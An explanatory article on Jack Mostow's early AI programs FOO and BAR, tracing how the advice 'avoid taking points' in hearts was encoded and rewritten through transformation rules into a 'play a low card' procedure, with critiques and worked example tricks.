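# How Mostow's FOO and BAR turned advice about playing hearts into executable procedures

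## Hearts, advice and the purpose of the two programs

FOO and BAR were computer programs that Jack Mostow, an American computer scientist, built between 1979 and 1983. Each took advice about the card game hearts, such as "avoid taking points", and rewrote it in stages into a procedure that a computer could carry out during play. FOO, short for First Operational Operationalizer, was the subject of Mostow's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. BAR came later and took over part of the planning of the rewriting.

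The two programs belong to a line of research on machines that people could instruct much as they instruct each other, by giving them advice. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, counted FOO among the first programs of its kind and traced the idea back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who had proposed an "advice taker" in the late 1950s. Mostow worked on a narrow part of the problem, how to get from advice to action. Advice can be clear, true and useful without specifying an action, and people work out what to do so quickly that they rarely notice doing it. FOO rewrote the advice in small steps, guided by a person, and a single piece of advice could take many steps.

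### The game

Hearts usually has four players, each with thirteen cards that the others can't see. They play thirteen rounds, called tricks. In each trick, the leader plays a card and the others follow in turn with one card each. A player who has a card of the suit led must play one. A player who has none, and so is void in that suit, may play anything, but a card of another suit cannot win the trick. Whoever played the highest card of the suit led takes all four cards and leads the next trick.

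Players score points for the cards in the tricks they take, with one point for each heart and thirteen for the queen of spades. The lowest score wins, so most of the skill lies in losing the right tricks and discarding dangerous cards on tricks that someone else will win. A player with a void in clubs, meaning no clubs left, can discard the queen of spades on a club trick and give its winner thirteen points.

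A player who takes every point card in the deal has "shot the moon", and under the common scoring that player gets no points while each opponent gets 26. Someone with a very strong hand may therefore try to take points, and an opponent who notices may take a heart on purpose to stop them. So "avoid taking points" is good advice for most deals but not all. An experienced adviser would know the exceptions but probably not think to mention them.

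Ellman explains the simplest version of hearts, in which hearts are the only point cards and nobody can shoot the moon. Mostow's thesis describes a richer version, which Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues later used for their experiments in *Learning to Use Operational Advice*. It has three players, who can shoot the moon but do not pass each other cards before the first trick. The jack of diamonds also has a special role (in the usual variant, capturing it takes ten points off a player's score).

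### Why clear advice can be impossible to carry out

Ellman describes a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts when another player leads the eight of hearts. The teacher plays the seven because it is the highest heart certain to lose the trick, and playing it now leaves lower, safer cards for later.

A beginner who had heard only "avoid taking points" might not find the seven, but would at least see that the queen was a mistake. Even that takes some reasoning. Players take points by winning tricks that contain point cards, and this trick contains at least one because a heart was led. The highest heart will win, and the queen beats the eight, while the seven does not. Suppose a program can only compare the cards it has in view and play one of them. The phrase "avoid taking points" doesn't connect with either ability. It mentions no card or rank, and taking points is a result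 of what everyone at the table has played by the end of a trick, rather than a move in hearts.

In Ellman's example the reasoning ends in certainty, but with other hands it may not. Suppose instead that the teacher holds only the jack and the nine of hearts, with two players still to come. Either card beats the eight, but whether it takes the trick depends on what those two players hold and which card they choose, and the teacher can see neither. The sensible choice for this trick is the nine, because the queen, king and ace beat either card but the ten beats only the nine. However, "play the lower card" is no longer the same instruction as "avoid taking points", because the teacher can follow it every time and still end up with the points.

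Other advice fails instead because the player can't tell whether its condition holds. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983), the paper that introduced BAR, uses the example of a warning against leading a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. As described above, that opponent might throw a point card onto the trick. The leader can choose which suit to lead but can't see the opponents' cards.

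Mostow called advice "operational" if the player can carry it out using only the information and actions available at the moment of play. Neither piece of advice is operational in this sense. Ellman, who took the definition from Mostow, states explicitly that whether advice is operational depends on the agent. For example, a hypothetical spectator who could see every hand could check the warning about voids just by looking, but the players cannot, although the advice is worded the same and is equally true for both.

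Operationalization means converting such advice into something executable. The earlier of Mostow's two definitions, in *Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979), describes it as transforming "well-defined but non-effective expressions" into ones that a machine can execute. In the technical sense used here, a procedure is effective if a machine can follow it step by step. Advice must be well defined before it can be operationalized, so "play cautiously" doesn't qualify until someone specifies what caution means in hearts.

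In the BAR paper, Mostow added in a parenthesis that the resulting procedure may be heuristic, meaning that it may help in most cases without guaranteeing the result. Hearts requires this allowance because no procedure can guarantee that the holder of the jack and nine will stay out of trouble. But if a procedure only has to help, the advice no longer has a single correct translation. Mostow reported that BAR could turn the same advice into very different procedures by applying different sequences of transformations. Someone then has to decide which of them is worth having, and the definition includes no criterion for that choice.

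### From the Rand project to FOO and BAR

The work grew out of a project at the Rand Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. *Knowledge acquisition, knowledge programming, and knowledge refinement* (Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, 1980) reported on two years of research into moving expertise from people into machines. According to the abstract of Hayes-Roth's Rand report, a person first supplied enough concepts, constraints and rules of thumb for the machine to perform at some minimal level. That knowledge was then refined repeatedly, based on what happened when the machine used it. A companion Rand paper, *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, covers both halves of this cycle, from converting advice into behaviour to diagnosing and repairing the faults in that behaviour.

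FOO came out of the first half. In their 1979 conference paper, Mostow and Hayes-Roth laid out a complete system for taking advice. A person would describe the task in ordinary language, give advice on how to perform it and define the concepts the advice relied on. The system would translate all this into an internal language, operationalize it, combine the pieces of advice and apply the result to the task. When the paper appeared, they were still building the part that would operationalize advice about hearts.

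Mostow completed the thesis on FOO, *Mechanical Transformation of Task Heuristics into Operational Procedures*, in 1981. A book chapter on converting advice into a search procedure and the conference paper on BAR both appeared in 1983.

FOO carried out one of the middle stages of the 1979 plan. *Automated Advice Taking*, a teaching page from Cardiff University, divides the whole process into five steps: requesting advice, interpreting it, operationalizing it, integrating it with what the system already has, and evaluating the result. FOO performed the third. Cardiff University's *Example Learning System* explains that a person first had to translate the advice from English into an expression in the style of the programming language LISP. "Avoid taking points", for example, became `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`. FOO also needed definitions of the hearts concepts in the advice and a set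 of transformation rules, which were general rules for replacing one expression with another and would work equally well outside hearts.

The thesis derives executable procedures from eleven pieces of advice, which Fürnkranz and colleagues sort into two kinds. Procedures of the first kind choose cards to play. "Avoid taking points" became two of these. One is a simple rule to play a card lower than the highest so far if the trick has points in it. The other searches for cards certain to keep the player from taking points in the current trick. Other advice in this group concerned gaining the lead, getting rid of a suit, and leading spades to force out the queen. Procedures of the second kind instead work out something about the state of the game, such as whether the queen of spades has already been played or whether an opponent is likely to be void in a suit.

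FOO treated each piece of advice separately, so two procedures can recommend different cards in the same position, and one procedure can recommend every legal card at once. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the operational advice did not include information on how to settle such conflicts or how to use a fact like "the queen has gone" when choosing a card. They also note that none of the card-choosing advice dealt with capturing the jack of diamonds or shooting the moon, although the thesis's version of the game included both. FOO therefore did not produce a program that could play hearts, and the 1979 plan had assigned the job of integrating the advice to another stage.

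Like FOO, BAR started from encoded advice and applied program transformations to reach an executable procedure. The programs differed in how transformations were chosen. BAR planned sequences of them and left a person to select among the plans. Neither program's task included reading English, reconciling one piece of advice with another or learning from lost games.

### Learning or programming?

The 1983 chapter appeared in *Machine Learning*, the first published collection of papers on that subject, in a part on learning from instruction. In *Review of Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig was not sure that learning was the most informative description of the work. He summarised Mostow's aim as finding domain-independent techniques for refining knowledge about a particular domain, and remarked that the work "can be thought of as an exercise in automatic programming". Automatic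 programming is the attempt to have a computer write a program from a description of what the program should achieve.

The label fits well, because FOO took a specification, "avoid taking points", with definitions of its terms, and produced code. It did not improve with practice or draw conclusions from games it had seen. Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, reached much the same view by studying advice-taking, and compared programs like FOO to a compiler for a very high-level language. (A compiler translates code a person can read into instructions a machine can run.) Jones also pointed out that people usually get advice when they are already stuck on a problem, whereas no problem solver existed until FOO built one from the advice. That makes FOO a poor model of a conversation between a coach and a player, but it also explains why the program could work on advice without a particular hand of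 cards.

Norvig added that Mostow had not presented the work in this way. That may be true of the chapter, but the earlier publications did so openly. The 1979 conference paper was subtitled "Some AI Methods for Assisting AI Programming", and the accompanying Rand note was titled *Machine-aided heuristic programming* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979). Ellman likewise saw a strong resemblance between Mostow's techniques and "transformational implementation", a method that Robert Balzer and colleagues had described in 1976 for deriving programs by transforming specifications.

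A compiler's output has to do what the source code specifies, but FOO often could not translate advice faithfully, because the advice concerned an outcome that the player could not fully control and cards that the player could not see. Some steps had to replace the advice with something weaker that a player could do. FOO also needed someone to tell it which rule to apply next, unlike an ordinary compiler.

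## Stating the advice formally and checking whether it can be carried out

FOO started from an expression that a person had already written, `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`. That person added `me` and `(trick)`, which have no counterpart in the English advice "avoid taking points", and so decided whose points mattered and over what period. Defining `avoid` and `take-points` required further decisions.

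### The language and its definitions

Mostow and Hayes-Roth described their internal language in 1979 as typed, applicative and similar to LISP. In LISP notation, the first word in parentheses names an operation and the rest are its inputs, so `(take-points me)` stands for the event in which the player takes points. A typed language sorts expressions into kinds, such as players, cards and events, so a program can reject an expression that puts a card where a player belongs. In an applicative language, a program computes by applying functions to inputs, without changing stored values. Replacing part of an expression with an equivalent therefore preserves the expression's meaning, which suits a program that works by making such replacements.

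Cardiff University gives FOO's expressions before and after the program replaced terms with their definitions, and a comparison of the two reveals what the definitions contained. `avoid` took an event and a period, and meant achieving that the event does not happen during the period. A trick was a "scenario", meaning a sequence of steps:

`(scenario (each p1 (players) (play-card p1)) (take-trick (trick-winner)))`

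Each player plays a card, and then the winner takes the trick. Taking a trick means taking the cards played in it, and taking points means taking at least one card from the set `(point-cards)`.

A hearts player would probably accept all of this without question, but the scenario leaves the order of play and the restrictions on legal cards to other definitions. World of Card Games' online guide, *How to play Hearts*, lists several such restrictions, including a ban on playing the queen of spades in the first trick. A program given only the scenario above would not rule out plays that the rules forbid.

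The definition of taking points also doesn't refer to winning the trick. A human player knows that whoever wins a trick takes any points in it, but FOO had to derive this from the fact that the winner takes the cards.

### What the encoding decided

The English sentence could be about the current trick or the whole deal, and the choice can change which card is best. The encoding has `(trick)` as its second input, so it is about one trick.

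In a hypothetical four-player deal with two tricks left, South holds the nine and two of hearts and plays last. West has led the five of hearts, North has followed with the three, and East, who has no hearts, has thrown the four of clubs. South has counted the cards and knows the opponents' last three are the six of hearts, the queen of spades and the eight of clubs.

If South plays the two, West wins the trick and South takes no points. But if West's last card is the six of hearts, West must then lead it, and South's nine wins the final trick, which includes the queen of spades, for fifteen points. If South plays the nine now instead, it takes three hearts, for three points. South then leads the two, which is certain to lose to the six.

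Playing the nine adds exactly three points to the player's score, while playing the two adds either none or fifteen. Only West or North can hold the six, because East has no hearts. If they are equally likely to have it, playing the two adds seven and a half points on average. A player thinking about the final score should play the nine, but the encoded advice favours the two because it is certain to avoid points in this trick.

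Replacing `(trick)` with a term for the whole deal would not correct this. FOO defines taking points as taking at least one point card, so taking three points and taking fifteen count as the same failure. If South had no points before these two tricks, playing the nine would guarantee failure over the whole deal, while playing the two would still have an even chance of success. The program would have to count points to choose the nine.

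In ordinary speech, "avoid" can also mean anything from "never do this" to "try not to". FOO defined it as a goal that the player either achieves or does not. This is weaker than a ban on particular cards, since it doesn't name any, and less useful than a graded preference, since it doesn't specify how much of another aim the player should give up to satisfy it. For example, "Get the Lead", another piece of advice from the thesis, requires the player to win a trick, and sometimes the only trick available has a heart in it. Fürnkranz and colleagues concluded that the card-choosing advice was best understood as a way to generate plausible moves rather than to choose a single best card.

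World of Card Games leaves room for shooting the moon, or taking all the point cards, by putting "normally" before its advice to avoid them. FOO's expression has no equivalent of "normally". Suppose that, under the common scoring, a player has taken 25 of the 26 points and the last heart is in the final trick. The encoded advice is to avoid that trick, which would leave the player with 25 points, although taking it would leave the player with none and give each opponent 26.

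Here the encoding matches the English sentence, which has no exception either. People who know hearts can understand an unstated exception, but a program working from the expression alone cannot recover one.

The exception is hard to state in a way that is both accurate and easy to check. "Unless I can take every point card" matches what an adviser would mean, but the player usually can't tell whether it holds, because it depends on the other hands and on how the opponents play. "Unless I have taken every point card so far" is easy to check from memory, but it is trivially true of every player until someone takes a point card, so the advice would not apply to anyone at the start of the deal.

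Even the meaning of "points" has to be decided in a version of hearts where the jack of diamonds takes ten points off a player's score. If `(point-cards)` contains only the hearts and the queen of spades, a trick with one heart and that jack counts as a trick to avoid, although winning it would improve the player's score by nine.

### Checking the terms one by one

Once the advice has a definite form, one can check whether it is operational in Mostow's sense. The player must be able to work out every fact the advice depends on and do what it calls for.

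A term for the cards in the player's own hand is easy to evaluate because the player can see them. So is a term for the cards already played, if the program keeps a record of them. Fürnkranz and colleagues noted that the thesis's procedures for judging the state of the game treated both kinds of information as known and used them to make predictions about the other hands.

After FOO had replaced `avoid` and `trick` with their definitions, the advice was still not operational. According to Cardiff University, this was because the term `(trick-winner)` usually cannot be evaluated. When a player is choosing a card, the trick normally has no winner yet, and the choice may help determine who it will be. Even a spectator who could see every hand might not be able to name the winner, because the remaining players may have several legal cards to choose from.

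The warning about voids can't be carried out as stated for another reason. It depends on whether an opponent has any cards in a suit, which is already settled when the leader chooses a suit, but the leader can't see the opponent's hand.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. Better information about the opponents' cards would solve the second completely but only narrow down the first. The program has to handle the first by reasoning about what the others might play, or by finding a condition on the player's own card that makes winning less likely.

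Whether a term is operational can also change during a trick. The last player can see the other three cards and work out who would win for each card in hand, so that player can evaluate `(trick-winner)`, as South could in the deal above. An opponent who fails to follow suit shows everyone that they are void in that suit. A fixed list of operational and non-operational terms would miss these cases. A program could instead try to produce a procedure that works from every seat but ignores information that the last player has, or one that branches according to who has already played.

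With four players, the scenario for a trick contains four card plays followed by the taking of the trick. The player controls only one of these five events, `(play-card me)`. The advice concerns `(take-points me)`, which refers to the player but isn't a move the player can make. To make the advice operational, FOO had to turn a goal about the trick's outcome into a condition on the card the player plays.

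### Jones's objection

FOO treated the encoded advice as a complete specification of what the adviser wanted, so anything missing from the encoding was missing from the program's task. In 1990, Jones objected to this way of treating advice, arguing that people never communicate everything relevant, but only enough for the listener to reconstruct the rest from context. A program that takes advice must therefore be able to infer what the adviser left out.

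Jones built a program, Brainstormer, to show what such inference might look like. It planned responses to terrorist crises and took advice in the form of proverbs. Its planner worked on a problem until it could get no further. Whenever it searched for a piece of knowledge and failed to find it, it recorded a query with instructions for using an answer. A user supplied a proverb only after the planner had stopped, and another part of the program, the adapter, tried to turn the proverb into an answer to one of the queries.

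In one example, members of the Palestine Liberation Organization had taken five American hostages and killed one, and the planner had to prevent similar crises. It could convert this goal into removing the cause, but it had no explanation for the crisis. The user then offered the proverb "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful".

The adapter classified this as an explanation of an illegal act. That matched three queries, about the hostage-taking, the killing and the crisis as a whole, and the adapter selected the last because an answer to it would cover the others. It still had no support for two claims, that the terrorists had been suffering and that this explained their actions. For the first, it found an explanation in memory that Palestinians were suffering because of poor living conditions in refugee camps. For the second, it assumed the user meant to assert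 the claim, which was allowed when only one unsupported claim remained. It would have prompted the user only if these methods had failed. The planner then suggested building public housing for the refugees.

A second proverb, "an old poacher makes the best keeper", required more inference. The adapter represented it as a rule for improving a plan of defence by giving the job to someone who fits the description of the attackers. But the planner had not generated any plan of defence, so no query matched. The adapter inferred that the user was trying to help, that the rule could help only if a plan of defence was useful, and that such a plan might deter future attacks. It therefore assumed such a plan, and the planner suggested hiring a former terrorist. For this, the adapter needed information about how the planner worked, including that it proposed plans before refining them.

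These examples show that a program that assumes its adviser is helpful can find a meaning that a literal reading would miss. They are weaker evidence that it will find the right meaning. In the housing example, the program accepted the link between suffering and the crisis because the user had offered the proverb, and it would have done the same for a sincere adviser who was wrong. Jones worked through the two proverbs but did not report how often Brainstormer recovered what an adviser meant. The program also received its proverbs in an abstract planning vocabulary, so it too started with some of the interpretation already done.

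Still, the approach would help fill the gaps in the hearts advice. Suppose a hearts program recorded its open questions, as Brainstormer did. If the question were which card to play to the current trick, "avoid taking points" would answer it for that trick only. If the question were whether to try to shoot the moon, the same advice would mean "no" and apply to the rest of the deal. The program could work out the scope from the question, whereas FOO needed a person to specify it by writing `(trick)`.

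### Whether meaning and execution can be separated

Mostow could have replied that working out what an adviser means and making the result executable are separate problems. The 1979 plan by Mostow and Hayes-Roth supports this, since it treated translation and operationalization as different tasks. On this view, Jones was criticising FOO for not doing a job that its designers had assigned elsewhere.

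The hearts encoding supports much of this reply. Even if a perfect interpreter had questioned the adviser and settled the advice's scope, its strength and every exception, FOO's work would still have been necessary, because the player could not name the winner of an unfinished trick or see an opponent's hand. Brainstormer's adapter likewise needed both rules for translating proverbs into the planner's vocabulary and methods for filling gaps.

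If no card is certain to avoid taking points, a program has to replace the original goal with a more modest one, and the choice of that goal depends on which losses the adviser would accept. Suppose one card has a 50% chance of taking a single heart and no other points, while another has a 10% chance of taking the queen of spades alone. The first takes half a point on average and the second 1.3 points. An adviser who cared about the score would normally recommend the first card. A program that maximized the chance of achieving the encoded goal of taking no points would choose the second, because it is less likely to take any.

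Choosing correctly required knowing that the queen is worth thirteen hearts. Anyone who knows the game knows this, but the person who encoded the advice left it out, and correct rewriting could not recover it from the expression alone. A more careful encoder could have included the cards' values, but would have had to foresee that a later step would need them, which is difficult before anyone knows which compromises the rewriting will require.

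In practice, a person also chose FOO's rewriting steps. Someone who understood the advice could reject a step that was formally allowed but would lead to bad play, and so restore some of the meaning that the encoding had lost.

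## Rewriting the advice into a rule for choosing a card

FOO turned "avoid taking points" into a rule a beginner could follow: play a low card in the suit led if the trick might contain points. The derivation, the full sequence of transformations from the advice to that rule, consists mostly of small replacements, and a person picked each one. Cardiff University prints the main expressions and skips some steps, but readers can usually infer the missing ones from the definitions.

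### From "avoid taking points" to "do not win"

The encoded advice was

```
(avoid (take-points me) (trick))
```

FOO began by unfolding, which means replacing a term by its definition. A LISP definition has the form `(lambda (inputs) body)`. To unfold a term, a program copies the body and puts the actual inputs where the named ones stood. The definition of `avoid` is `(lambda (e s) (achieve (not (during s e))))`. With `(take-points me)` as the event `e` and `(trick)` as the period `s`, the advice becomes

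```
(achieve (not (during (trick) (take-points me))))
```

The player must make sure not to take points during the trick. Unfolding `(trick)` then replaces the word with the scenario in its definition, so `during` covers two events, `(each p1 (players) (play-card p1))` followed by `(take-trick (trick-winner))`.

This is longer than the original and no easier to carry out, but a program can now examine "each player plays a card" separately from "the winner takes the trick". It could do very little with the word `trick` alone.

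FOO separated them by case analysis, which splits an expression about a whole event into expressions about its parts. If a player takes points during a trick, it happens either while the players are playing their cards or while the winner is taking them. Cardiff goes straight to the outcome of this step, but the split itself would look like this:

```
(achieve (not (or (during (each p1 (players) (play-card p1))
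                          (take-points me))
                  (during (take-trick (trick-winner))
                          (take-points me)))))
```

The first possibility is empty, because playing a card puts it on the table and gives nobody anything. A person sees that at once, while a program needs some ground for it. One technique in this derivation was intersection search, which starts from two concepts and looks through their definitions for something they share. Taking a trick and taking points both come down to taking cards, and playing a card does not, which would be reason enough to drop the first possibility. Since "either something impossible or X" means the same as X, the expression shrinks to

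```
(achieve (not (during (take-trick (trick-winner)) (take-points me))))
```

FOO then unfolded the two remaining compound events, taking the trick and taking points, into events about single cards. An event that happens while the winner gathers up several cards must happen while the winner takes one of them, so there is a second, smaller case analysis inside this step. The player now had to make sure that no pair of cards, `c1` from `(cards-played)` and `c2` from `(point-cards)`, made this true:

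```
(during (take (trick-winner) c1)
        (take me c2))
```

In words, "I take c2" must never happen during "the winner takes c1". This wording is awkward, but it describes both events as someone taking a card, so a program can match one against the other.

That is what partial matching does. It compares two expressions and finds the conditions under which they would describe the same thing. Here `(take (trick-winner) c1)` and `(take me c2)` agree on the operation and differ in the two inputs, so they describe one event if the trick winner is me and the two cards are the same card. FOO could replace the whole `during` expression with those two conditions:

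```
(achieve (not (exists c1 (cards-played)
                (exists c2 (point-cards)
                  (and (= (trick-winner) me) (= c1 c2))))))
```

Cardiff describes the outcome of the match as a hypothesis. That caution is reasonable, because the replacement is safe only if the match covers every way of taking a point card. If some other event in the trick could also give a player points, a player who avoided the matched event could still take points. In hearts, players take cards only by winning tricks, so the replacement is safe.

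The rest is tidying. The condition about the winner doesn't depend on which cards `c1` and `c2` are, so it can stand by itself. What remains is that some card belongs both to the cards played and to the point cards, and FOO had a shorter name for that:

```
(achieve (not (and (have-points (cards-played))
                   (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

The advice now amounts to "do not win a trick that has points". A hearts player would call this a restatement of the original, because players connect taking points with winning the trick without noticing. The work went into making that connection explicit.

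### From "do not win" to "play a low card"

The player usually can't name the winner of a trick while choosing a card, so the advice still wasn't operational. Cardiff then skips to the final expression. Ordinary logic and the rules of hearts are enough to reconstruct most of the missing steps, although FOO may have taken them in another order.

"Not both A and B" has the same meaning as "if A, then not B". The advice can therefore become a conditional, with `=>` for "implies":

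```
(achieve (=> (trick-has-points) (not (= (trick-winner) me))))
```

A player can fail to win either by playing a card of another suit, or by playing a card of the suit led that somebody else's card beats. Substituting this for `trick-winner`, with `higher` as a stand-in for whatever comparison FOO used, gives

```
(achieve (=> (and (in-suit-led (card-of me)) (trick-has-points))
             (exists p2 (players)
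               (and (in-suit-led (card-of p2))
                    (higher (card-of p2) (card-of me))))))
```

If my card is in the suit led and the trick has points, then someone else must have a higher card of that suit in the trick. This version keeps the meaning and is the first to mention `(card-of me)`, the only thing in the trick that the player controls. But it also depends on cards that other players may not have played yet, which determine both whether the trick will contain points and whether one of them will beat mine.

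FOO's final expression avoids both difficulties by asking for less. It has the form `(achieve (=> condition requirement))`, with these two parts:

```
condition:    (and (in-suit-led (card-of me))
                   (possible (trick-has-points)))
requirement:  (low (card-of me))
```

The player now needs to know only that the trick could have points, and can play a low card without knowing that it will lose. The leader's card always belongs to the suit led, so the condition covers leading as well as following.

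Cardiff prints this last formula with `>=` in place of `=>` and omits a closing bracket. The arrow must be the right reading, because `>=` in LISP means "greater than or equal to" and compares numbers, whereas both inputs here are statements that are either true or false. If someone typed in the printed version and the machine counted true as 1 and false as 0, the expression would fail only when the card was low and the condition did not hold. This would reverse the advice by forbidding low cards in safe tricks and permitting high ones in dangerous tricks.

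### What the rules knew about hearts

None of FOO's transformation rules mentioned hearts. The knowledge of the game was in the concept definitions, such as those for `trick` and `void`. The unfolding rule would treat a definition from chess or accountancy the same way. Mostow also ran some tests in music composition, although hearts remained the main subject.

The steps above fall into a few kinds:

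| Step | Kind of rule | Effect on the meaning | Knowledge of hearts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `avoid`, `trick`, `take-trick`, `take-points` and `trick-winner` | Unfolding | None | Definitions of the hearts terms |
| Separate playing the cards from taking them | Case analysis | None, if the parts make up the whole event | The sequence of events in a trick |
| Drop the part in which nobody takes a card | Intersection search, then logical simplification | None, if the definitions are complete | Definitions of playing and taking |
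| Equate "I take a card" with "the winner takes a card" | Partial matching | None, if there is no other way to take one | None beyond the unfolded terms |
| Turn "not both" into "if ... then not" | Logical simplification | None | None |
| Replace "has points" with "could have points" | Approximation | Stricter | What the player knows of the cards |
| Replace "somebody beats my card" with "my card is low" | Approximation | Different, and neither stricter nor looser | The ranking of the cards |

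Some derivations in FOO and BAR took more than 100 rule applications, though many of these were repeated uses of the same rule. Unfolding, for example, occurs five times in the derivation just described. Rules that contain nothing about hearts can make only small, formal changes, which helps explain why the derivations were so long. An inference that a card player makes in one thought ("points go to the winner") becomes a series of replacements. A rule reading "to avoid points, play low" would have produced the result in one step, but the person who wrote it would already have done the reasoning, and the rule would be useless for any other advice.

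The general approach and the word "unfolding" come from work on improving programs. Rod Burstall and John Darlington described a small set of rules for this in *A Transformation System for Developing Recursive Programs* (1977). Unfolding replaced a call to a function with the function's body. Folding did the reverse, replacing an expression that matched a function's body with a call to the function. Used together, they could turn a clear but inefficient program into a more efficient one that did the same job.

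A small hypothetical example shows how. Suppose `double` makes a copy of a list with every number doubled, `total` adds up a list, and a programmer wants the total of the doubled list:

```
f(list) = total(double(list))
```

As it stands, the program builds a second list only to add it up and throw it away. Take a list that begins with the number a and continues with some remainder, called rest. Unfolding `double` gives the total of a list that begins with 2a and continues with `double(rest)`. Unfolding `total` turns this into `2a + total(double(rest))`. The second term now has exactly the form of the original definition, with `rest` in place of `list`, so the programmer can fold it:

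```
f(a, rest) = 2a + f(rest)
```

With a separate line for the empty list, whose total is zero, this program adds the doubled numbers as it goes and never builds the second list. The rules derived this improvement from the definitions, where it was already implicit.

FOO's derivation follows the same pattern. It expanded definitions until it could connect two distant concepts, simplified the result, and replaced it with a shorter name. The step that turned "some card is both a played card and a point card" into `have-points` was in effect a fold. Dividing a trick into playing and taking resembles handling empty and non-empty lists as separate cases.

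Unlike FOO, Burstall and Darlington started with a program that already ran, and their rules changed how it reached its answer without changing the answer. (They still had to make sure the new program finished, because a careless fold can define a function as itself, and such a program runs forever.) FOO started with an expression that a player couldn't evaluate. A player can't learn which cards are still to come from rules that only preserve meaning, so a derivation that used only such rules would have stopped at "somebody else must have a higher card".

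### Steps that changed the advice

The meaning-preserving steps are also puzzling, because it is not obvious how they bring the advice closer to action if they add nothing to it. Dietterich and Bennett described this as a paradox in *Varieties of Operationality*: an agent that accepts a goal, rewrites it and then achieves it must have been able to achieve it all along. They resolved the paradox by separating the agent that rewrites the goal from the agent that acts on the result. FOO could look up definitions and follow their consequences, while the player needed only to look at cards, judge them low or high and play one. The player could then achieve the goal because FOO had already done the reasoning.

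They define a goal as achievable for an agent in some environment, within limits on time and other resources, if there is a sequence of actions that the agent will perform when given the goal and that will achieve it. "Play a low card" passes this test whenever the player has one. "Take no points" does not, and a player who is given the first goal may still fail at the second. The result therefore depends on how closely the two goals agree, which the last two steps of the derivation determined.

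The step to `possible` used a general rule that lets a program replace any statement with "this is possible" and treat the new statement as true unless the player knows the original is false. Every trick that will have points is one that could have them, so the new condition covers every case the old one did. It also covers tricks that turn out to have no points, so the player may sometimes be careful unnecessarily.

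The step to `low`, by contrast, can err in either direction. Twelve cards of a suit can beat the two and none can beat the ace, so a low card is more likely to lose, other things being equal. FOO also had a rule that replaced a statement with "the probability of this is high", which would be a natural way to connect the two expressions. But a low card can win when nobody else has a higher one in the suit, and a high card can lose when someone plays a higher one, so a player can follow the resulting rule and take points, or ignore it and take none.

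LEXCOP, a related system that Richard Keller designed on paper in 1983, explicitly classified such effects. It divided its transformations into those that kept a concept the same, those that narrowed it, for example by adding a condition, and those that widened it, for example by dropping one. By that classification, `possible` widens the set of tricks to which the hearts rule applies. The step to `low` fits neither the narrowing nor the widening kind, because it includes some bad cards and excludes some good ones.

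For this advice, Fürnkranz and colleagues list a simple rule from the thesis, which is to play below the highest card so far if the trick has points in it. A card lower than the highest one already played in its suit is certain to lose, whereas a card that is merely low might win. But the rule applies only when points are already on the table, so it doesn't help a player who leads, or one who plays a high club second before the last player throws the queen of spades on it. The "low card" rule covers both positions.

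Dietterich and Bennett used the "low card" rule as their example of a useful approximation. They argued that it won't guarantee a score of zero in a particular game but will tend to keep the number of points down. They therefore proposed to judge a rewritten goal by its utility, a number that expresses how well the player's actions serve the original goal. The player acts on "play low" but is judged on "avoid taking points". A rule can then earn credit if the player takes one point instead of fourteen, although both results fail the all-or-nothing goal that FOO started from.

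This is a sensible standard, but FOO could not apply it. Neither the rule for `possible` nor the one for `low` measured how much the change would hurt a player's score. *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories* (Ellman, 1989) later tried to fill that gap with a program called POLLYANNA, also developed partly on hearts. Mostow sat on the thesis committee. POLLYANNA started with a correct account of the game that took far too long to compute and applied general simplifying assumptions to it, such as treating every legal value of an unknown quantity as equally likely. It then tested the resulting approximations on examples from a teacher, measuring how often they were wrong and how much computation they needed.

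Several of POLLYANNA's candidates were equivalent to rules of thumb that people already used, including one called Dump High Rank. That rule seems to conflict with playing a low card. Ellman recognised that one exact theory can yield many simplified ones, which may give conflicting advice, and that choosing between them requires information from another source. POLLYANNA got that information from examples, while FOO relied on its user to judge which simplification was harmless.

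### Trying the rule on some tricks

The following hypothetical tricks have four players, named after the points of the compass. According to Pagat, an online reference for card games, the ace ranks highest, the two ranks lowest and there is no trump suit. Play goes clockwise, so West plays after South.

North leads the ten of spades, and East, whose only spade is the queen, has to play it. South holds the king and the four. The trick already contains thirteen points and both of South's cards are in the suit led, so the rule calls for the four. The four loses to the queen, so South takes no points. The king would have taken all thirteen unless West played the ace. The rule is best suited to tricks like this one, and South would also have played the four under the thesis's other rule.

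Suppose two tricks are left and South has the lead, holding the three of diamonds and the nine of clubs. West has the two of diamonds and the jack of clubs, North the queen of spades and the king of clubs, and East the five of hearts and the ace of clubs. Points are possible whichever card South leads, and the three is the lower card, so South leads it. West has to follow with the two, North discards the queen, and East discards the heart, so South wins the trick and takes fourteen points.

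If South leads the nine of clubs instead, West, North and East must all follow suit with higher clubs, and East wins a trick without points. East then leads the five of hearts. Nobody else has a heart, so East wins that trick too and takes the queen of spades. South takes no more points by leading the higher card.

The fault comes from replacing "somebody beats my card" with "my card is low". The earlier expression would have given the right answer, and South could have evaluated it. A player who has kept track of the cards knows that the two is the only other diamond left, so the three cannot lose. The player also knows that the missing clubs are the jack, king and ace. At least one opponent must hold one of these and follow suit with it, so the nine cannot win. FOO made the approximation to cope with missing information, but the finished rule ignores that information even when the player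 has it. The rule also fails if every opponent is void in the suit, since any lead then wins, including a two.

The step to `possible` causes a milder error. Suppose the players follow a rule that bars point cards from the first trick. East leads the two of clubs, and South's only clubs are the ace and the three. This is the ideal time for South to get rid of the ace, because the trick can't contain any points. But a program would treat points as possible and play the three unless some definition supplied this restriction, and the definition of `trick` does not.

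With the restriction in place, the condition would be false and the rule would let South play either club, without favouring the ace. The encoded advice concerns only one trick, and both cards are equally safe for that trick. The reason to play the ace now is that it will be dangerous later, and the derivation couldn't produce a reason that wasn't in the expression it started from.

Several tricks later, North leads the nine of clubs. East plays the six, and South must play the ace because it is South's only remaining club. West has no clubs left and discards the queen of spades, so South wins the trick and takes thirteen points.

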